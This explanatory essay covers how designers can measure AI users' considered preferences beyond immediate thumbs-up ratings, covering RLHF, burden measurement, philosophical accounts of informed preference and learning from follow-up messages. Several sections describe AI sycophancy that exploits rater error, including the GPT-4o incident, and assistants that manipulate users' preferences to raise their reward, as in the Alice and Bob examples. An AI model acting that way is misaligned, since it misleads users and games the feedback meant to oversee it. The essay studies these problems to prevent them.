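# How to find out what AI users prefer on reflection without burdening them

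## What a considered preference is and why it is hard to collect

A considered preference is what a person prefers after adequate information, thought or experience. With AI assistants, it is the judgment a user would make of an answer after checking it, thinking it over or experiencing its results. An immediate rating is a judgment a user gives during the conversation or right after it, such as a click on a thumbs-up button. Companies that build assistants routinely collect immediate ratings, which take a user a second or two, and use them to train models and decide which version to release. Considered preferences are much harder to collect. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much information or thought is adequate, and a designer has to choose a working answer before measuring anything.

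Suppose a user who wants to open a café asks an assistant whether her business plan is sound. The assistant warmly praises the concept, the location and the careful budget, but doesn't suggest that she check her assumption that rent will take a tenth of her sales. She clicks thumbs-up and signs a lease the following week. Given the rent in the lease and the street's actual foot traffic, rent will take nearer a quarter of her sales.

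Signing the lease was her choice. It is weak evidence about the quality of the answer, because she might have signed whatever the assistant wrote, and a company that treated the signature as a sign of good advice would be counting a harmful decision as a success. The thumbs-up is her immediate rating, which shows that the answer pleased her or seemed useful given the information she had that evening. Her considered preference is what she would say about the same answer if she knew the true rent figures, or after a month working behind the counter. She might then wish the assistant had asked where her sales forecast came from.

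She may reach a different verdict after checking the figures than after running the café. In an hour of checking, she can learn whether the answer was careful. After a month of trading she knows how things turned out, but that also depends on the weather and on whether the bakery next door closes, and a café can do well despite bad advice. She may also check the figures and stand by her thumbs-up, because she had already made up her mind and wanted encouragement. A considered preference is often harsher than an immediate rating, but the definition doesn't require this.

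For many requests the distinction hardly matters. Someone who asks for a recipe in metric units can see at once whether the answer is any good. But *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points to tasks such as choosing a product, planning a trip or drafting an important message, where users often give feedback before they have acted on the answer, checked its claims or seen its consequences. Their ratings could change later, though how much they do is an empirical question.

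### How a rating becomes behaviour

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual ways of collecting ratings. An assistant may show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, or show two answers to one prompt and ask the user which she prefers. Companies also pay evaluators to compare answers, often on a scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce such a scale to a win or loss before training, so a slight preference for a friendlier tone can count as much as a strong preference for the answer with the correct rent.

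Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these judgments into behaviour. When OpenAI built the first ChatGPT, it took messages from conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, generated several alternatives to each, and had the trainers rank them. From the rankings it built a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and produces a number, *r*, standing for how highly people would rate that answer. The usual way to fit such a model to pairs of answers assumes that

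P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

and adjusts the scores until the choices people made are as probable as possible. In the last step the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can repeat the whole cycle with fresh comparisons.

These steps don't correct errors in the ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of people in the café user's position prefer the warm answer to a sober one on the spot, though most of them would prefer the sober one after checking their figures. The fitted reward model scores the warm answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and training makes the assistant warmer. More ratings would not help. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many raters, but when most raters err in the same direction, more ratings only make the estimate of that error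 more precise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists among the method's debated pitfalls that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgment. Lambert's example of a bias that passes from data to model is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Instructions to evaluators often fail to cover it.

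OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company's early view was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It began to withdraw the update within days. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell from this episode how much the thumbs data contributed.

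OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the fault. The company had tried the new model on a small number of users and judged it by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which all looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' signals were positive. It had trained the model partly on immediate approval and then tested it with immediate approval, so the test was unlikely to expose the fault. A few months later, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI promised to better measure long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

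A paid evaluator could rate the answer instead of the user, and would have no personal reason to want the café plan praised. Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, suspects that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. But the evaluator does not know how much of her savings the user can afford to lose, and will never learn what happened with the lease. Paid evaluators can check the rent figures for her, but they cannot supply her considered preference, because it depends on what she wants as well as on the facts.

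### What burden consists of and how to measure it

Burden is the time and mental effort a request takes from the user, the interruption it causes, and the private matters it discloses. A request can be light in one of these ways and heavy in another. A question that takes two seconds to answer may still interrupt the user during a difficult email, or send a private conversation to a company's servers.

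Time is the easiest to measure, since software can record how long a person takes to answer a question after it appears. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, timed a questionnaire in much this way, from the end of its introduction to the last rating. But this method misses work done elsewhere. If the café user spends an hour looking up rents to answer a question, that hour is part of the question's burden, even though the answer is a single click.

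The standard instrument for measuring mental effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and colleagues developed at the NASA Ames Research Center in the 1980s. Anyone may use it without permission. Respondents rate a task they have just done on six scales by marking a line for each, which the software converts to a number between 0 and 100. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, they choose the one that contributed more to the task's workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the respondent chose it, from 0 to 5. The table applies the definitions in the NASA manual to an invented case in which the café user has just answered a follow-up question about the assistant's advice.

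| Scale | What it covers | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 60 | 5 |
| Frustration | Feeling irritated, stressed or discouraged | 50 | 4 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work to do as well as she did | 40 | 3 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 20 | 2 |
| Performance | How successful she thinks she was, from good (0) to poor (100) | 30 | 1 |
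| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | 0 | 0 |

The overall workload is the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by its weight, divided by 15, the total of the weights. In this example, that is 690 / 15 = 46. Many researchers skip the paired choices and take the plain average of the six ratings, which Pahr and Di Bartolomeo call the "raw" version. The raw score here is about 33, because the physical scale, which is irrelevant to answering a question on a screen, now counts as much as the others. Researchers therefore need to say which version they used and compare only scores calculated the same way. They also need to explain the performance scale on the screen, since it runs from good to poor while the rest run from low to high, and NASA acknowledges in its instructions that this order has confused people.

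The full procedure for measuring burden takes 21 responses. Attaching it to a thumbs-up button would make no sense, because it would take users far more effort than the request itself. It belongs in a pilot study, where a small group of volunteers tries several ways of asking before one is shown to ordinary users.

No measure of interruption is as well established as the NASA-TLX, so designers have to rely on indirect signs. Software can record how many requests a user receives in a week, how often they appear while she is typing, what share she dismisses and how long she takes to return to what she was doing. Each of these signs is ambiguous. For example, she may dismiss a request because it came at a bad moment or because she had no opinion to give.

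Disclosure is an easy burden to overlook because the user may not notice it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks either thumb, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years. Anthropic removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback, and may train models on it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the whole conversation attached to feedback even when the user has opted out of training. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio tells people not to submit feedback on conversations that include sensitive, confidential or personal information. A café plan that includes the owner's savings and lease terms would fall under that warning, so a user who followed it could not rate the answer. A designer can measure this part of burden by listing what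 each response transmits, how long the company keeps it and who may use it, and by recording how many people decline after reading the list.

### Why the most useful judgments cost the most

The judgments most valuable to a developer usually require time, information or thought, which users least want to give. To judge the advice well, the café user would have to check her rent or trade for a month, then remember the answer and distinguish its mistakes from her own. By then she has already used the advice, and her reply would mostly benefit other people. The thumbs-up required none of this checking or thought, so it didn't reflect any.

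Letting people answer in their own words does not remove the difficulty, because they still have to be willing to think about their answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) draws on a survey that asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to describe how an AI model should behave. Because the replies were brief, the paper treats them as "top of mind" preferences, influenced by what respondents had recently seen in the media, and does not claim that they reflect deep thought.

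Watching what users do saves them the trouble of answering questions, but it can intrude on their privacy. *Modeling and Optimizing User Preferences in AI Copilots* (Afzoon, Jahanandish et al., 2025) lists user fatigue and the cost of labelling as limits of explicit feedback. For implicit feedback, which is evidence of preference in what people do or say anyway, it lists privacy and sparse information. Access to the café's bank account, for example, would show how the business was doing without anyone having to ask the owner. But few owners would agree to it, and the balance would not show what she thought of the advice.

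Choosing between two nearly identical answers takes a user only seconds, but the developer learns almost nothing from the choice. In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that ChatGPT had asked him to make such a choice, and at other times to choose between two wrong answers. Lambert reproduces a comparison ChatGPT gave him in which the two answers are also very similar. Developers therefore have to weigh the burden of a question against what they learn from the answer, and an hour of one user's attention may teach them more than a second from each of several thousand users.

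### The decisions a designer faces

Before writing any question, a designer has to decide which preference to measure, such as what the café user thinks of the advice once she has the right rent figures, or what she thinks of it after a month of trading. The designer then looks at what she reveals without being asked, for instance by coming back to ask the assistant how to end a lease early. If that is not enough, the designer can ask her again days or weeks later, or show her a simulated outcome so that she doesn't have to wait. Finally, the designer chooses the form of the question, which might ask her to compare two answers, rate one or explain what was missing.

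How often and how much to ask users depends on whether their answers could change what the developer does, since other questions take up their time for no benefit. A game may get some people to give attention that they would refuse to a survey, though it may also change what they say. The designer must then correct for differences between people who reply and people who don't, because owners whose cafés have closed, for example, may be the least inclined to answer a message about them. The designer also needs to check the result against something other than more immediate ratings, which OpenAI did not do adequately when it tested the GPT-4o update.

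## Deciding which preference to ask about

Philosophers and economists developed the best-known accounts of considered preference to explain what is good for a person. Each account sets conditions that a preference must meet to count, and a designer can turn those conditions into a question. Applying different accounts sometimes leads to different conclusions about what the same person prefers at the same time, so a designer who picks a question without choosing an account may not know what the replies measure.

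### Four accounts of what a person really prefers

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from his true ones. Manifest preferences are those his behaviour shows, even if they rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for him. People do want things that are bad for them, which he thought could only mean that their present aims conflict with preferences they hold at some deeper level.

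The café user's thumbs-up and her lease both express manifest preferences. Her true preference is what she would think of the warm answer if she knew the true rent, had redone the sums and had calmed down. A designer could approximate it by showing her the correct figures when she is calm and asking, "Knowing this, would you rather have had the answer you got, or this more critical one?" The result is approximate because the figures correct only one false belief, and she may hold others.

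Harsanyi's measure of social welfare excludes true preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. If the café owner still wanted help spreading a rumour about the bakery next door when calm and fully informed, that would be a considered preference, but a developer would have no duty to satisfy it.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt asked more of the person, who had to confront a desire by picturing the relevant information repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy and counted a desire as rational if it survived. Nobody argues with the person about what is worth wanting. The café user would read the correct figures and then, on several different days, picture the empty shop on a wet Tuesday and the rent leaving her account. Researchers would ask her how much she values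 the encouragement she received, using the same question before and after the exercise.

Critics of Brandt worried that enough of this treatment might make almost any desire fade, even a harmless one. He replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually diminish it. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* rejects this reply because "would" still refers to a merely conceivable case. A designer can avoid this dispute by having volunteers go through the exercise and recording what happens. But the exercise may take each volunteer hours, so it suits a pilot study better than a product.

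In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person, A, is what an idealised adviser, A+, would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual position. A+ is A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination and faultless reasoning about means and ends. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. His informed counterpart knows this, and also knows how unpleasant Lonnie will find clear fluids, but would still want him to want them instead.

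The informed person is advising someone who lacks her knowledge, so her advice may differ from what she would want for herself. Railton points out in a note that A+, who has full information, doesn't want more but may well want A to look for some. After a month of working in the café, the owner doesn't need rent explained, so if a designer asks whether the old answer is useful to her now, she may say no even if it was a good one. The better question is, "What should the assistant have told you that evening, given what you knew and how you felt?" She might reply that it should have put the rent question at the top and kept the friendly tone, because blunt criticism would have made her close the chat.

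In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt discusses desires about one's own desires, such as those of an addict who wants the drug and also wants not to be moved by that want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites his work when it separates a person's longer-term commitments from her wants of the moment. The café user wanted praise, but she may also wish she were less easily won over by it. On an account built from Frankfurt's idea, this wish is her considered preference. A designer could ask her, "When you're excited about a plan, should the assistant look for faults even if you'd rather be encouraged?" She needs no new facts to answer, which keeps the burden low but also means her answer may rest on a false belief, such as that criticism always paralyses her.

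If she learns the true rent, pictures the empty shop and still prefers the warm answer, her preference would pass Harsanyi's and Brandt's tests. It would fail Frankfurt's if she is ashamed of needing the encouragement. Railton's adviser might or might not approve of it, depending on whether she would have signed the lease without that knowledge, whichever answer she read.

### Whether a single informed standpoint exists

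In the mid-1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether anyone could occupy the position that these full-information accounts describe. Sobel argued that to compare two lives properly, a person must know what each is like from the inside, and that one experience changes how the other feels. The café user would have to know what three years of running the shop would be like, and three years of staying in her office job. But the office feels different to someone who has run her own business than to someone who never left. No one who knows both lives can appreciate each the way someone who had known only that life would. Rosati argued that what a person notices and cares about depends on her character, so someone altered enough to appreciate every possible outlook may have changed so much that the original person has no reason to accept her verdict.

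Railton had anticipated part of this. He wrote that if A+ finds several options equally good, then A's good is plural, which is no defect in the idea. He also addressed whether A+ has definite desires at all, noting that we can often tell how someone's wants would change after a small change in belief. Lonnie, on learning what milk would do to him, would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief might consist of many such small ones, so we could work out what A+ wants step by step, provided that the order of the changes makes no difference. Railton called this "a big 'if'", and Sobel's objection is partly that the order may matter. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the account can hardly achieve all its goals at once.

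A designer who asks about a single answer doesn't need the full-information adviser. She can supply two or three facts and stay within the range where, as Railton observed, we have fairly definite expectations. She can also test whether the order of the facts matters by showing half the users the rent figures first and the other half the news about a competitor first. If the two groups reach clearly different verdicts from the same facts, there is no single informed preference to report for that decision.

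### Preferences that the question creates

All this assumes that a preference exists before anyone asks about it. Gambling experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began around 1970 give reason to doubt that. They offered people a bet with a good chance of a small prize and a bet with a poor chance of a large one. Many said they would rather play the safer bet, yet asked for more money to sell the riskier one. If people were looking up a stored ranking, the two answers should have agreed. Kanwal and Tran collect related findings, including Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's result that people view a medical treatment more favourably when its results are presented as survival rates rather than death rates. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference also helps to form it.

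The café user may therefore choose the sober answer over the warm one when she sees them together, but give the warm one more stars when she sees each alone. Neither response is necessarily a mistake. Railton similarly admitted of his own account that merely reflecting on preferences tends to change the ones people express, so anyone who attributes interests to people should allow for this effect.

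Some preferences exist before anyone asks about them, though. Kanwal and Tran describe layers that change at different speeds, from momentary wants through goals and commitments to broad values that can persist for generations. They also cite research in which making a choice changed people's preferences most often when those preferences had been weak or uncertain. The café user probably has a firm wish to keep her savings but no settled view on how many compliments an answer should contain. If she expresses the same preference when asked in two different formats, a designer has some reason to think she already held it. If her replies differ, the accurate record is that she has no settled preference, and a developer who trains on either reply alone will be training on an effect of the question's format.

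The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) took the criticism further. They objected to what they called preference purification, the habit in behavioural economics of treating an inconsistent choice as an error and then trying to recover what the person would have chosen without it. They argued that this pictures each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology offers no evidence that such an agent exists. Someone who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter may have made no error of fact or logic, so her choice may still depend on the display after every error is corrected.

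This is a serious objection to Harsanyi if he means that complete and consistent true preferences already exist beneath the ones people express. It is a weaker objection to modest corrections. The café user was mistaken about her rent, and a designer can correct that belief and ask her again without any theory of a hidden self. Infante and his co-authors rule out the next step, in which the designer decides that her liking for a friendly tone is also an error and removes it on her behalf.

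### Whether more thought gives a truer preference

On most of these accounts, careful thought should bring a person closer to what she really wants. In 1993, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues tested a version of that idea with a few dozen students and five posters, two of them art prints and three humorous. Some students wrote down why they felt as they did about each poster, while a control group did not. Each student then chose one to take home. In the control group, 95% chose an art print, compared with 64% of those who had written down their reasons. About three weeks later, the students who had written down their reasons were, on average, less satisfied with their choice.

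Wilson and his colleagues explained this by suggesting that some reasons are easier to put into words than others. A student can easily say what is funny about a caption, but may struggle to say why she likes a Monet. When she has to give reasons, she finds the ones that come easily, adjusts her opinion to fit them and chooses a poster on that basis. The adjustment later wears off, but she still has the poster. A café user who has to justify her rating might likewise praise the clear headings and forget a vague feeling that the answer was too easy on her.

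Later evidence is mixed. In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and Zeger van Olden repeated the poster task with three groups, who chose at once, after deliberate thought, or after a distracting task. Weeks later the distracted group was the most satisfied, which the researchers took as evidence that people decide well when they think unconsciously. But Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) found no reliable advantage for distraction in complex choices, based on a large replication with 399 participants and a meta-analysis. Their participants judged options described by lists of attributes, so the result bears more on unconscious thought than on whether giving reasons spoils a choice of poster. An earlier experiment by Wilson, Dolores Kraft and Dana Dunn (1989) suggests that the original effect is limited, because explaining their attitudes changed people's minds mainly when they knew little about the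 subject.

So the evidence against reflection comes largely from small studies of matters of taste, in which people explained their preferences without learning any new facts, as when students wrote down why they liked a poster. Checking the rent gives the café user a fact she lacked, and nothing in Wilson's experiment suggests that she would be worse off for knowing it. A designer who wants both a verdict and an explanation should collect the verdict first. To test whether explaining changes what users choose, the designer can ask a random half of them to explain before they choose.

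### When the assistant changes the preference

An assistant may also change what its users want, and then it isn't obvious which of their preferences it should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. An assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her. She then ends up eating badly but sincerely content, which would have horrified her at the start.

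The paper's mathematical model lets the person's standard of judgment vary. Reinforcement learning usually scores each action with a fixed function *R*. The model instead uses *R*_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including her beliefs and emotions, which the assistant's actions can change. To add up the scores over a conversation or a year, a developer has to choose which θ to use for scoring each step.

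Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos. Before he is converted, Bob scores the first step of this influence at −100. Afterwards, he scores each further step at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the total after *n* steps of influence is −100 + 100(*n* − 1), which is positive from the third step onwards. A system that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Planning fewer steps ahead doesn't always prevent harmful influence, because a system can gain from clickbait within a single step.

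They compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, as she then is | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores her earlier objections, so almost any influence can pay |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock in her early views, or make her later self miserable |
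| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become without the assistant | Gives up on improving her judgment beyond that, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the assistant leaves the development of her preferences unchanged | May leave the assistant almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later steps | Makes the assistant less capable and still allows quick influence |
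| Privileged reward | One version of the person, whom the designer considers correct | Somebody has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, each comparing the assistant with having none | Often only inaction passes |

Asking people later belongs in the second row. Carroll and colleagues put standard RLHF there too, because evaluators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. With a longer delay, the café owner has time to find out the true rent. But the assistant also has a month to tell her that every new business loses money and that she is doing brilliantly, so a favourable rating at the end might reflect the advice or the reassurance.

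Relying on the user's earlier preferences is no safer. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will keep pushing him to continue. We also can't tell from the mathematics which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues note that one can keep every number in Bob's case and change the story so that the influence seems welcome. The same equations might fit an assistant that turned the café user from a dreamer into someone who checks her forecasts.

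Kanwal and Tran accept that assistants will influence people and propose five limits on how they do it. One is reflective endorsement: when the person looks back at the end of the period, her dissatisfaction with what happened must stay below a set tolerance. Alone, this limit would have the same fault as the final-reward objective, but the other four restrict how the assistant may earn her approval. Bounded influence caps how far her preferences may differ, in total and at any one step, from those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor. Epistemic integrity requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind her preferences do not grow. Under the remaining two, the assistant should avoid setting her momentary wants against her deeper commitments, and should keep her options open while her preferences are uncertain. Under these limits, the café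 owner's later approval would carry less weight if the assistant had won it by telling her something false about how new cafés usually fare. Kanwal and Tran only sketch the proposal, and leave others to choose the distances, tolerances and baseline.

An assistant could also measure its advice against the person a user says they hope to become. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) shows that the assistant would still have to choose between the values the user began with and those she professes today, which Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. Holding to the original values may mean ignoring a real change of heart, while following the current ones may help her excuse a lapse. In Lang's example, a lapsed vegetarian rejects the assistant's reminder and says that this isn't who she is. She may mean that the assistant never understood her, or that she has since changed. Her wording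 can help distinguish the two, since saying she "never" held the value suggests the first and saying she "no longer" holds it suggests the second. But she may also be giving in to temptation and disowning a value she still holds, and in that case she could say either.

Lang proposes that the assistant and the user reason the matter through together, but his rule for judging a change of mind is useful even without that dialogue. An abrupt, large and poorly explained change needs more justification than a small one with a clear motive. Suppose the café user told the assistant in January always to challenge her figures, and in March, an hour before meeting the landlord, she asks it just to be supportive. The request is sudden and comes just when criticism would be hardest to hear, so the assistant should ask her about it. If she had explained that an accountant now checks her figures, the assistant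 could simply comply. Lang supports the rule by analysing cases, and gives no experiment to show that an assistant could reliably tell a momentary lapse from a real change of mind.

MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, observe that people often give an AI system a task without a complete goal and discover what they want as they go. They also expect AI systems to influence how users think about ethical questions, and users' views on how to reflect. If so, a user who later judges the assistant is never wholly independent of it.

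None of this work gives a general rule for choosing between a user's earlier and later judgments, but a designer can record both and find out what happened in between. If the café owner changed her mind after reading her own bank statements, her later judgment deserves more weight, because the assistant did not write the statements. If she changed it after a month of conversations with the assistant, her later judgment is weaker evidence, and the designer should compare her with similar owners who used a different version or hardly used the assistant at all. That comparison gives a rough, practical version of Kanwal and Tran's baseline.

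### Four targets a designer can measure

Nobody can measure what a person would want with perfect information and unlimited time, but a designer can measure four things that approximate it in different respects. The designer should state which of the four a question is meant to measure before writing it.

| Target | Question for the café user | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Informed preference | "With these rent figures in front of you, which answer is better?" | The designer chooses which facts to show |
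| Experienced preference | "After a month of trading, what should the assistant have told you that evening?" | Luck, memory and the assistant's own influence |
| Stable preference | The same comparison twice, some weeks apart and in different words | A fixed opinion can be fixedly wrong |
| Standing rule | "When you show the assistant a plan, should it look for faults before it encourages you?" | People may approve a rule in general and resent it in practice |

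Informed preference is adapted from Harsanyi and limited to facts that a designer can supply. It suits answers whose quality depends on facts that can be checked within minutes, such as the terms of a lease, the side effects of a medicine or the price of a laptop elsewhere. It is a sensible default where such facts exist, because the user doesn't have to wait and the assistant has little time to influence her. It works poorly for a request such as a birthday poem, where no missing fact would change her preference.

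Experienced preference suits advice about jobs, courses, habits and homes, where a person has to live with the result to know whether she likes it. She may know the hours a café owner works, for example, and still not know whether she will mind them. Experienced preference also takes the longest to measure and is the most exposed to the problem of the final self. The question should follow Railton and ask the user what the assistant should have told her at the time, so that she doesn't rate the advice lower because of bad luck, such as a month of rain.

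For tone, length and style, a designer may care less about how deep a preference is than about whether users have one at all. The designer can test this by checking whether users' choices are stable over time. With two options, people choosing at random would repeat their earlier choices about half the time, so an 80% repeat rate is only 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A developer who wants to store a lasting setting, such as "prefers short answers", should require stability first. But a preference may be stable because the person never met a reason to change it, and Bob the conspiracy theorist would give the same answers every week. When the stakes are high, a designer should use stability only alongside one of the other targets, as a check on it.

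The standing rule, which draws on Frankfurt's idea, is how the user wants the assistant to treat her in future, including when she feels differently. It suits behaviour that recurs across conversations, such as how readily the assistant disagrees, and one answer can spare her dozens of questions. Developers already write such rules without asking her. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, contains draft instructions for an assistant that advises on serious choices. Its author describes it as a tentative note after a couple of days' work. It proposes that the assistant decide whether to question how a user has framed her problem by asking "would the user thank you for this reframe, either now or in hindsight?" Under the same draft, the assistant should hold back if it expects the challenge to frustrate the user,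 and press harder as the stakes rise. The café user would have been annoyed that evening and perhaps grateful in the spring, so the instructions support both challenging her and holding back. The assistant has to guess which reaction matters more to her, unless she has already chosen a rule.

For the choice to be meaningful, she has to see what she would give up under the rule. Before asking whether she wants more sober replies, a designer could show her the one the rule would have produced to her own plan, including its criticism. She must also be free to change the rule later. The best time to invite a change is an ordinary day when she isn't discussing a plan, since a request to drop the rule while she is excited about one is the kind Lang finds hardest to distinguish from a lapse.

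## Reading the signals users already give

Once a designer has chosen which preference to measure, the easiest evidence to collect is what users already do. They reply to an answer, correct it, edit a draft, leave, come back another day, or click thumbs up or down without being asked. Collecting these signals takes none of their time, but a signal can only reflect what the user knew when she gave it. It therefore comes close to her considered preference when she could already tell how good the answer was, but otherwise it can be far off.

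### What each signal can show

Follow-up messages are the most informative of these signals. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) sort the feedback in them into five kinds: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out a fault and correcting it, pointing out a fault without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praise. A correction is the most useful because it contains the missing fact. If the café user writes, "Rent will be a quarter of my sales, not a tenth," the developer learns what was wrong with the answer and what she wanted instead. But she can only correct an error she has noticed. A rephrased request is harder to interpret, since she may have worded the first one badly or changed her mind.

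Many corrections concern only the person who makes them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter a sample of complaints from real conversations, and it kept the 47.9% that it judged would apply to anyone asking the same question. The filter was meant to drop cases such as a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. Such replies are poor training data for a model that serves everyone, but they are good evidence of what that user wants.

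Edits show detailed preferences. If the assistant drafts a letter to the landlord and the café user softens the second paragraph before sending it, she has compared two versions with some care, because she is signing it. The edit shows which wording she preferred, but not whether she should have sent a letter at all. A draft sent without edits is ambiguous too. A developer who counts edits would record it as a perfect success, but the user may later regret sending it, as in Anthropic's example of a user who sends a confrontational message exactly as its assistant, Claude, wrote it.

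An abandoned chat could mean that the user got what she needed, gave up, was interrupted or went to check the answer. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users had tested ChatGPT's praise by giving the same prompt to a rival assistant, searching the web or consulting books. Unless they returned to the chat to complain, OpenAI would have seen only that they left. So some of the users who think hardest about an answer may leave no sign in the chat of what they concluded.

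A user who keeps coming back expects to get something from the assistant, but she might come back every evening for reassurance while her café loses money. What she says when she comes back is better evidence, for example if she asks in the spring how to end her lease. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) suggests training assistants on actions such as purchases, returns, edits and cancellations, because "Actions carry no courtesy" and a cancelled booking can expose a failure that the user couldn't see at first. Kongsilp hasn't tested the idea and acknowledges that behaviour is also a biased signal.

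A thumbs-down is easier to interpret than a thumbs-up. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up might mean that the answer was correct, or just that it was pleasant to read. Users also volunteer instructions. Noshin and colleagues found that some people used personas and carefully worded prompts to make ChatGPT less flattering. If the user means such an instruction to last, it is close to the standing rule described earlier, and it can be collected without asking users to do anything more. However, only people who have noticed the flattery and dislike it give these instructions. Other users in the same study sought affirmation because they were isolated or coping with trauma.

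### How a model can learn from a reply

Developers usually don't train on users' follow-up messages, because the messages have no scores attached. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to train on them without labels. The method relies on language models' existing ability to write a better answer after reading a complaint about the first one.

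A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To see how the method works, suppose the café user asks about her plan, the model praises it, and she replies, "Don't flatter me, check my numbers."

1. The software takes the probability that the model gave to each token of its answer when it had seen only her request.
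2. It gives the same model her request again, now with her reply added as a "future user message" to guide the answer. The model writes nothing new. The software calculates how probable each token of the original answer has become.
3. It scores each token by the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

A_i = ln [ P(token i, given the request, her reply and the earlier tokens) / P(token i, given the request and the earlier tokens) ]

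4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely in future and tokens with negative scores less likely.

Suppose the probability of "wonderful" falls from 0.20 to 0.02 once the model has her reply, and the probability of "budget" rises from 0.10 to 0.12. With these invented numbers, "wonderful" scores ln(0.1), or about −2.3, and "budget" scores about +0.18, so training discourages "wonderful" strongly and encourages "budget" a little. In an example from the paper, a user asks for a formal rewrite of an email, and the method penalises "Hey", "Just" and "Quick" in the first draft. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the method self-distillation because the model that has seen the reply teaches the same model without it.

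They also show how the scores relate to preferences. Under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model uses the reply, the score for a whole answer *y* to a request *x* is

r(x, y) − ln Z(x, y)

where *r* is how much the user values the answer and *Z* is a normalising term. Training on replies would then raise the user's own hidden score without anyone having to ask for it. But that is her score just after reading. If the café user replies, "Thank you, that's exactly what I needed to hear," the same calculation will probably strengthen the praise.

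The researchers trained four small open models on about 50,000 exchanges from real conversations with older OpenAI models. These came from a curated set of conversations with complaints, corrections or requests for revision, which make up roughly 3% of a larger collection. For one of the four models, Qwen3-8B, they repeated the training on a random sample of the same size from the full collection.

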